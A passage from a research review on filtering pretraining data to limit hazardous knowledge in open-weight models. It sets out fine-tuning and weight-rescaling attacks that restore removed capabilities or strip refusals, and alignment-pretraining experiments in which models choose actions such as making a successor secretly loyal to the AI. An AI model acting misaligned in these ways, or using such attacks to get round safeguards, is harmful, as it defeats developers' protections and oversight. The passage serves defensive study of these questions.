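If rescaling can make a model learn more slowly, a developer might use it as a defence. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, had tried something similar in February. Their method, SpecDef, greatly increases the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent has to take small steps where curvature is high, because larger ones overshoot. For the loss ½Lθ², a step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηL, so training diverges if η is greater than 2/L. Raising the curvature L by a factor of 10,000 requires steps 10,000 times smaller, and steps that small may no longer change the weights.

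SpecDef raises the curvature by increasing the largest singular values of some weight matrices. These values measure how much a matrix can stretch its input. SpecDef then adds layers that cancel the stretching, so the model's output stays the same. The researchers tested it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. With a strong enough setting, fine-tuning diverged at every learning rate they tried, while the model's general abilities hardly changed.

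But the same paper proves that an attacker who knows about the defence can undo it. The attacker can reduce the largest singular value, M, to its k-th root by adding at most k − 1 layers for each original one. For example, if M is 10,000, three extra layers for each original layer reduce it to 10. Under some technical assumptions, the result applies to any defence that slows training by raising the curvature without changing what the model computes.

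A filtered model gives different answers from an unfiltered one, so filtering isn't a defence of this kind. An attacker can speed up the filtered model's learning by rearranging its weights, but still has to supply any facts the model can't infer from what it knows.

In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues also compared the strongly filtered model with nine models that had gone through unlearning or similar treatment. At the highest learning rate tested, the filtered model took about 126 steps to pass 60% on WMDP's biology questions, and the other nine took between 20 and 66. However, those nine were all versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much more knowledgeable model, and the comparison didn't include the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. In the October test, which did, the unfiltered model reached 60% on the training questions only 25 updates sooner than the filtered one. The two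 tests trained the models differently, but the October result suggests that much of the filtered model's apparent advantage over the other nine came from its weaker starting point.

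## Filtering tokens and isolating knowledge during pretraining

The Deep Ignorance filters kept or discarded whole documents, so they could keep a hazardous paragraph in a document on another subject, or discard the harmless text in a document on a hazardous one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show measurable dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the closely related subject to preserve. Filtering had a larger effect on the larger models. Two other methods change the training itself. Selective gradient masking confines knowledge of a subject to parameters that the developer can delete, and DETER repeatedly trains the model to be bad at predicting text on the subject.

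### Finding the medical tokens

Models can learn from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. In their corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained some medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards roughly as much nonmedical text as medical text, and still leaves many short medical passages in the corpus.

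To label tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Another language model identified 600 of these features as related to medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 responded to it unusually strongly. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".

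Labeling an entire corpus this way would cost too much, so the researchers used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of medical tokens it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.89 out of 1 on held-out web pages.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves them in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. If m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, training minimises

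$$-\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The model still reads the medical tokens as context for later ones, so it can learn something about how people use them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which hides the words completely but leaves gaps in the text.

In 521-million-parameter models, token filtering consistently harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did at the same loss on medical text. The comparison covered filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens.

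### Effective compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford convert it into computing. Suppose that a filtered model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a loss of L_f(C) on medical text. From unfiltered models of several sizes, they estimate C_b, the amount with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The effective compute slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C)$$

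For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Training compute in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so the model with document filtering predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model with token removal about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating below the sizes tested, which makes the exact number uncertain.

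Loss masking acts directly on the loss, so measuring loss could overstate how well the method works. The researchers therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect on subjects less related to medicine. In free-form answers to common health questions, token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers about tenfold, while document filtering reduced it less. For example, when asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

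### What the trend implies for larger models

The slowdown grew with model size because filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones. Suppose that the unfiltered models' medical loss falls in proportion to C raised to the power −α_b, and the filtered models' in proportion to C raised to the power −α_f, with α_f smaller than α_b. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$C_b \propto C^{\alpha_f/\alpha_b}, \qquad S \propto C^{\,1-\alpha_f/\alpha_b}$$

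If α_f were half of α_b, using 100 times as much compute would multiply both the slowdown and C_b by 10. The filtered model would therefore get better at medicine even as it fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. So a very large filtered model could still exceed a fixed level of dangerous ability, even if the slowdown grows with scale.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

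In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same widening gap in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from general language skills, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned most of these skills, so more of its progress depends on text about the subject.

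None of these models is nearly as large as a leading system. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from documents in the prompt. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because unsafe capabilities might emerge from harmless text. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Relearning medicine

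Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models' loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU. The table shows how much fine-tuning text the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed.

| Method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
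| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

RMU looked far stronger before the attack, when its medical loss was about three times as high as with token removal, but most of that difference disappeared within a few updates. The fine-tuning needed for the attack, as a share of pretraining compute, fell with model size for every method. It fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with size.

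Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend for filtered protein models, where the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining tokens, rose with model size. The two results may be compatible. All the protein models trained on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more tokens, so the share could fall even if the number of fine-tuning tokens rose. Even for the largest protein model, restoring performance on viral proteins cost at most about $80 in computing, because the missing sequences are mostly public and an attacker can train on them.

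A lack of pretraining data on a subject might also make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training chat versions of their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The model pretrained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary requests. The model pretrained with document filtering generalised poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

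Earlier studies found that filtering toxic text makes models harder to align on toxic requests. The researchers suggest that medicine is different because a model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't, whereas toxic text often uses familiar words. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to set different rules for topics within the removed subject.

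### Errors in the labels

Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by flipping some of its labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further increases had less effect. Lowering the threshold for removal can compensate, because the filter then catches more medical text. It also removes more harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This worked for models of up to 521 million parameters, though the most aggressive filters made performance worse on all subjects.

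Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than those trained on labels for each token. A stronger token classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels corrected some of the mistakes in them, but a stronger document classifier trained the same way did not. Timing mattered more than label detail. Starting to filter 40% of the way through pretraining made filtering about ten times less effective.

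### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) addresses the problem of unwanted text that nobody has labelled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed it from gradient routing, a 2024 method that directs the training updates from chosen data to chosen parameters. Instead of discarding text on the unwanted subject, SGTM stores what the model learns from it in a small reserved part of the network. To isolate biology, the researchers reserved 64 of the 4,096 hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

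| Text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Everything else | All | All |

Text with other labels trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. The original version of gradient routing blocked signals travelling backwards through the network, which also distorted the updates to parameters that were supposed to learn. SGTM calculates all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

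Labelled examples make the reserved parameters good at the subject. Unlabelled text on the same subject then mostly changes those parameters too, an effect called absorption. To measure how much knowledge still escapes, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They define leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

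In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because an ordinary model learns from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

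The researchers also trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and compared SGTM with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, where 99% less corresponds to about a 100-fold slowdown. The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring the biology loss back to the unfiltered model's level.

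| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the same amount of compute to train on more text about other subjects. The model treated with RMU recovered its biology knowledge after only 13 million tokens of fine-tuning. SGTM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering, but not clearly better. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a biology-filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that the two were equally good at other subjects, and both recovered after about the same number of updates. SGTM's stronger advantage is that it removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter while keeping more knowledge of related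 sciences.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filter normally discards the text it removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of it as a negative example. They removed the documents that a classifier ranked as most medical, up to 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step on the most medical quarter of the removed text, in the direction that makes this text less probable. Leaving aside the optimiser's adjustments, this suppression step is

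$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; D_F)$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, D_F is the medical text, η is the ordinary learning rate, and c sets the suppression strength. In the main experiments c was 5, except in the largest model, where it was 3.

An optimiser keeps running averages of past updates, and DETER needs separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. In a test with a 113-million-parameter model, suppression left the loss on biology 0.57 above the unfiltered model's with separate averages and 25.6 above it with shared averages.

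The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

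At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as much text as document filtering, and token removal needed about twice as much. Token removal's advantage was much smaller than the roughly ninefold one in Rathi and Radford's largest models.

The timing of suppression seems crucial. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, with a penalty to protect its other knowledge. The model then needed only 1.06 times as much text as one with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER.

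DETER is also relevant to Rosati and colleagues' argument that a lack of information doesn't guarantee slow relearning. A DETER model has trained against some of the removed documents, so its weights carry information about them, yet it relearns more slowly than a perfectly filtered model, whose weights carry none. Its resistance might therefore depend partly on how its weights represent what it computes. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling attack would be a natural way to test this. Glarou and Jaggi tuned the attacker's learning rate but report no rescaling attack.

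All these attacks used very little training. The 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER amount to 0.01% of the model's pretraining data and about 50 updates, and the filtered model recovered in two or three updates. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens. Part of the difference probably comes from how success was measured. In the DETER experiments, the unfiltered model hadn't been fine-tuned on medical papers, so the other models could catch up partly by adapting to the style of such papers. When the 521-million-parameter models matched it on papers, their loss on the correct answers to medical questions was still higher, by 2.32 with DETER and 1.54 with document filtering.

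In a longer attack on the two largest models, DETER remained more effective than document filtering on medical questions, but by the end it was no better than token removal.

DETER did modest damage to other knowledge. In the largest model, it raised the loss on general web text by 0.01 compared with no filtering. It raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token removal. Starting suppression later in pretraining increased resistance but usually did more damage to biology knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

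### Mistakes, costs and trusted users

| | Token filtering | SGTM | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the subject that the classifier misses | The model learns from it | Mostly changes the reserved parameters | The model learns from it, though suppression may counteract this |
| Harmless text that it flags | The model doesn't learn it | Deletion removes what the model learned from it | The model doesn't learn it and may train against it |
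| Main cost | Running a classifier on every token | About 5% of training compute | About 2% more compute and a third to a half more memory |
| Restoring the knowledge | Further training | Keeping the reserved parameters | Further training, which suppression slows |

SGTM has the best evidence that it tolerates sensitive text the labels miss. Roland and colleagues tested a related method, GRAM, which adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and trains it mainly on text about that subject. When half of the training text had no labels, GRAM's loss on the removed subjects matched that of an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for data filtering. GRAM did clearly better, but it still left much of the knowledge in the model.

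Glarou and Jaggi handled the two kinds of mistake by using different thresholds for filtering and suppression. Their filter caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. For suppression they used a stricter threshold, and 94% of the documents it selected were medical. They didn't test how DETER performs with a worse classifier.

A company that kept the reserved parameters could run a full version of the model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and a restricted version for everyone else. However, with the settings that best removed biology knowledge, SGTM's full version was also poor at biology, performing only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. With looser settings, the full version matched an unfiltered model trained with 70% of the compute, and the restricted version matched one trained with 12%, compared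 with about 5% for data filtering. These were early experiments with a small model.

GRAM seems better suited to this purpose. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch on any combination of them. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five versions they compared would have cost five times as much. They haven't tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning, and their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a similar approach in reinforcement learning, sending updates from detected bad behaviour to a separate set of parameters.

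With token filtering, a developer could make a full version of the model by training the filtered one further on the removed text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker. A developer could do the same with DETER, but the resistance meant for attackers would slow the developer too.

A company that wants to publish a restricted model's weights has to first delete the parameters or modules reserved for the isolated knowledge. Legitimate users who download the model would have to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning, just as an attacker would.

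## Filtered training data in released open-weight models

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the Deep Ignorance models. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks only from the data for the later stages of training, so the base model probably kept most of what it had learned about security. On Moonshot's own test, the released model still wrote working attacks for 81% of the software flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 on filtering data before pretraining, but neither tested whether training on the removed text would restore the knowledge.

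### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it received more post-training (the training that follows pretraining), although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this ability to security-related text in the mid-training data (a smaller, more selective collection used for further training in text prediction) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

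For the public release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company didn't want open weights to advance cyberattacks beyond what any AI could already do. It didn't try to remove the model's hacking ability completely, because it wanted organisations to be able to check their own software with it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are now on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

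### What the exploit test measures

*Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes Moonshot's test. The tasks reproduce real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it has to write an attack that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string. It has three attempts and no strict time limit.

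*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Antipov points out that the model starts the test with a hint and the vulnerable code, so 81% doesn't mean it can break into eight programs out of ten.

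The difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro may also be due to chance. The four scores match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks out of 21. If each score is a simple count, a test with fewer than 100 tasks must have 21, 42, 63 or 84 to produce all four. If it had 21, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much by chance. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released model is unlikely to be due to chance.

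Maier welcomes the comparison because few developers publish anything like it. Even if it is accurate, the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Either a lot of security material got through the filter, or most of the hacking ability came from general training in programming and long tasks. Moonshot favours the second explanation. If that is right, a developer can't filter out much more of the ability without making the model worse at programming.

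The scores come from the company's own test, but government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had examined K3 in July. Their work, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a benchmark on turning a known flaw into a complete attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall and leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Different tests aren't directly comparable, but this supports Moonshot's view that K3 was fairly weak at such attacks.

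### The unfiltered base model

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", and Maier also concludes that they share a base. The removal therefore came after K3's pretraining. If K3 was pretrained on the usual mixture of web text and code, its corpus included a great deal about software security, and the base model's coverage of the subject is intact.

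Coverage theory then predicts that fine-tuning would restore the lost skill more easily than it would in a model pretrained on filtered data. This is an inference, because nobody has compared the two kinds of model at this scale. Rathi and Radford's results with small models give it some support, since filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining.

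The exploit scores also suggest that the skill is easy to elicit. If all the tasks were equally hard, solving 81% within three attempts would mean that about 42% of single attempts succeed, compared with 54% for the version without the removal. The released model would then need five attempts instead of three to match the other version's score. A policy that always succeeded would have a coverage coefficient of only about 2.4, so someone fine-tuning the model with only a reward signal would find plenty of successes to reinforce. However, real tasks differ in difficulty, and success on the ones the model failed may be far rarer.

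The 90.5% score isn't an upper limit for fine-tuning either. The version with that score learned hacking from material that happened to be in general training data, whereas an attacker would choose the data deliberately.

The model's size may be a bigger obstacle than the filter. Although the model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, the full set takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and few groups have the hardware to fine-tune it. K3's weights were already public, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports, but an attacker who started from K3 would have to repeat much of the post-training that Moonshot has already done for K3.1 Pro.

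In October, Antipov wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the weakened skill. Outside groups have been able to find out since Moonshot published the weights on November 4, but none seems to have reported a fine-tuning test by early December.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examined two questions before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

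Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with access to web search, and another for hacking.

The biology version scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one of the four main tests and below it on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model, like o3, was below "High".

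Training on 264 competition challenges hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges stayed within the margin of error of the original model's, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training away refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too early. This fits Moonshot's observation a year later that improving general skills also improved hacking.

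Repeated attempts would help an attacker more than the extra training did. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 tries per challenge would be enough to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably be noticed.

### What OpenAI's filter achieved

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, using filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the usual share of several biology datasets. To see whether the reduction mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs similarly on general tests but didn't have its biology data halved. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they were about equally good at biology.

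Coverage theory gives little reason to expect a different result. Halving the amount of some kind of text in a corpus doubles the ratio of the target policy's probability for that text to the corpus's. This factor of two is negligible next to the factors of thousands or millions that make a behaviour hard to reach. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the two models differ in other ways, and it provides little evidence about the filter for hazardous text.

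Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little from quickly pretraining gpt-oss on more biology. That may be true of ordinary biology, which the model's training data already covered well, but it doesn't follow for the documents that the filter removed. The researchers acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend more on world knowledge than on reasoning, and that adding the removed documents back might have further increased the model's abilities. They didn't try this, so their worst case leaves out the attack that would most directly test the filter.

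Web search partly makes up for this omission. Most of the biology version's improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from browsing, which can supply facts missing from the corpus. For an attacker with internet access, a gap in the corpus matters only if the missing facts are hard to find online or hard to use.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, but it has studied the same kind of filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered corpus and one on the full corpus. Both models in a pair were trained on the same number of documents.

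Filtering reduced accuracy on questions from the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores on general knowledge, prose, code and harmless science showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model had little of the targeted knowledge to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering would remove from a leading system.

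The researchers tested six ways of recognising harmful text, using documents that language models had written for the purpose. The most accurate was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running the large model over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they had it check what the small model flagged. Surprisingly, filtering with this combination slightly raised the pretrained model's score on the harmful questions, whereas filtering with the small model alone lowered it.

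Chen, Tucker and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents. A developer therefore cannot show that a filter works by reporting only its accuracy. The useful measurement is of the pretrained model's knowledge.

They left fine-tuning tests to future work. The Deep Ignorance study, published the same month, shows why those tests are needed, since circuit breaking also looked effective there until the researchers fine-tuned the model.

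### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how commonly developers filter pretraining data. In Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the Deep Ignorance study, called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and copyright worries. She took OpenAI's remarks on gpt-oss and GPT-4o as hints that it does some filtering. O'Brien wrote in 2025 that he had seen little about filtering from developers of open models.

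Moonshot's 2026 statement is more specific because it includes scores with and without the removal. But Maier notes that the announcement gives no information on the training data or computing, so outsiders can't tell how much material the company removed. According to Maier, Moonshot also justifies the release on the grounds that closed models available to the public for at least three months are still better at cyberattacks. OpenAI similarly gave weight to other open models scoring at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests.

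Such comparisons are reasonable for a single release, because an attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another. But they set no fixed limit. Under Moonshot's rule, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever the leading companies improve their models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

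### Evidence that a release resists fine-tuning

No test can establish that a model will never be useful for harm after fine-tuning. A developer could support a narrower claim, for example that fine-tuning with $1 million of computing and the published literature on a subject would not bring the model up to a stated level of ability. That level has to be absolute, and the tests have to measure ability rather than willingness to answer.

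The most useful experiment would fine-tune the filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model on the same data, recording both models' scores as training continues. Moonshot has such a pair. If the released, filtered model caught up after a few hundred examples, filtering would have achieved very little. If it stayed behind through the longest practical training run, the filter would account for much of its resistance to fine-tuning. The unfiltered model's scores would also show how much of any gain comes from new learning that would have happened without a filter.

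The developer should include the removed material in the attack, since no one else is certain to have all of it. The result shows whether filtering still protects the model when an attacker has that material. If the model quickly learns the subject from it, any safety comes from the material being hard to obtain, and the developer then has to show that it is. This would be difficult for software flaws, which researchers routinely publish so that others can fix them. It might be easier for unpublished laboratory know-how.

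Attackers will also combine methods, so a test has to allow web search, many attempts, example answers from stronger models, and the weight rescaling that sped up learning in a filtered Deep Ignorance model. The gpt-oss study included web search and many attempts. It also briefly tried example answers from stronger models for hacking, but they helped little. Outside teams should repeat the work, since the developer has an interest in the result and may miss an attack.

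The number of test tasks also matters. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 81.0% and 90.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 210 independent tasks per model. A test of 21 tasks could miss a real effect of filtering or make a useless filter look effective.

Any such result also goes out of date. The gpt-oss test used the best training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and stronger models that could supply example answers have since appeared. A developer can't withdraw published weights, so it needs enough margin below the dangerous level to allow for attacks that don't exist yet.

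## Changing what pretraining text says about AI

Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic filtered text to limit what a model can do, but pretraining text might also affect what a model is inclined to do. The web is full of stories and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns to predict such text might behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means acting against what a system's developers and users intend. In their study, adding text about well-behaved AI made a model choose bad actions much less often, but didn't protect it against later fine-tuning on harmful examples.

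### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. The first was trained on ordinary text, using the unfiltered pretraining run from the Deep Ignorance study. For the second, a word filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including any that mentioned OpenAI or the fictional AI Skynet. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

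The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt said it was an AI. All four models had the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations.

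| Text about AI | Before post-training | Before, textbook questions | After post-training | After, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |

Text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. The text also worked when added late. A version that had these documents only in a final billion tokens of pretraining had a rate of 0.9% on the first set of questions before post-training and 14.4% after. Fiction with kind AI characters had much less effect than documents about the specific situations in the test.

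The harm from ordinary text about AI is harder to estimate. Choosing at random gives 50%, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% may mean it had little preference either way rather than a learned tendency to misbehave. Its answers also depended more on the order of the options than the other models' did. The filter removed neutral news and software articles along with stories of dangerous machines, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the stories.

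### Where filtering did worse

Post-training didn't reduce how often the filtered model chose misaligned actions. The rate stayed about the same on the first set of questions and rose by four points on the textbook questions. Post-training greatly improved the model trained with extra text about misbehaving AI, which ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

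The timing of the documents about misbehaving AI also matters. When they appeared only in the final billion tokens, the rate was 73.5% before post-training and still 47.5% after.

Filtering also added little once a model had trained on the documents about well-behaved AI, sometimes helping slightly and sometimes hurting. Among the models that saw those documents late in training, the filtered one chose misaligned actions 12.4% of the time when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, compared with 9.4% for the unfiltered one.

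Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a personality test's measures of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned too little about how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. Post-training removed most of these differences.

### Whether the old behaviour returns

Tice and colleagues first reported, in December 2025, that harmless fine-tuning undid much of the post-training. After about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the unfiltered model and the one trained with added text about misbehaving AI returned to roughly their rates from before post-training. When the revised study repeated the test with 728 million tokens, all four models kept roughly the rates they had after post-training. The revision also changed the models, for example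 by adding the invented documents throughout pretraining instead of only near the end, so it isn't clear why the result changed.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a theory of when such a rebound should happen. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned response. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one-token responses, a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes S in proportion to

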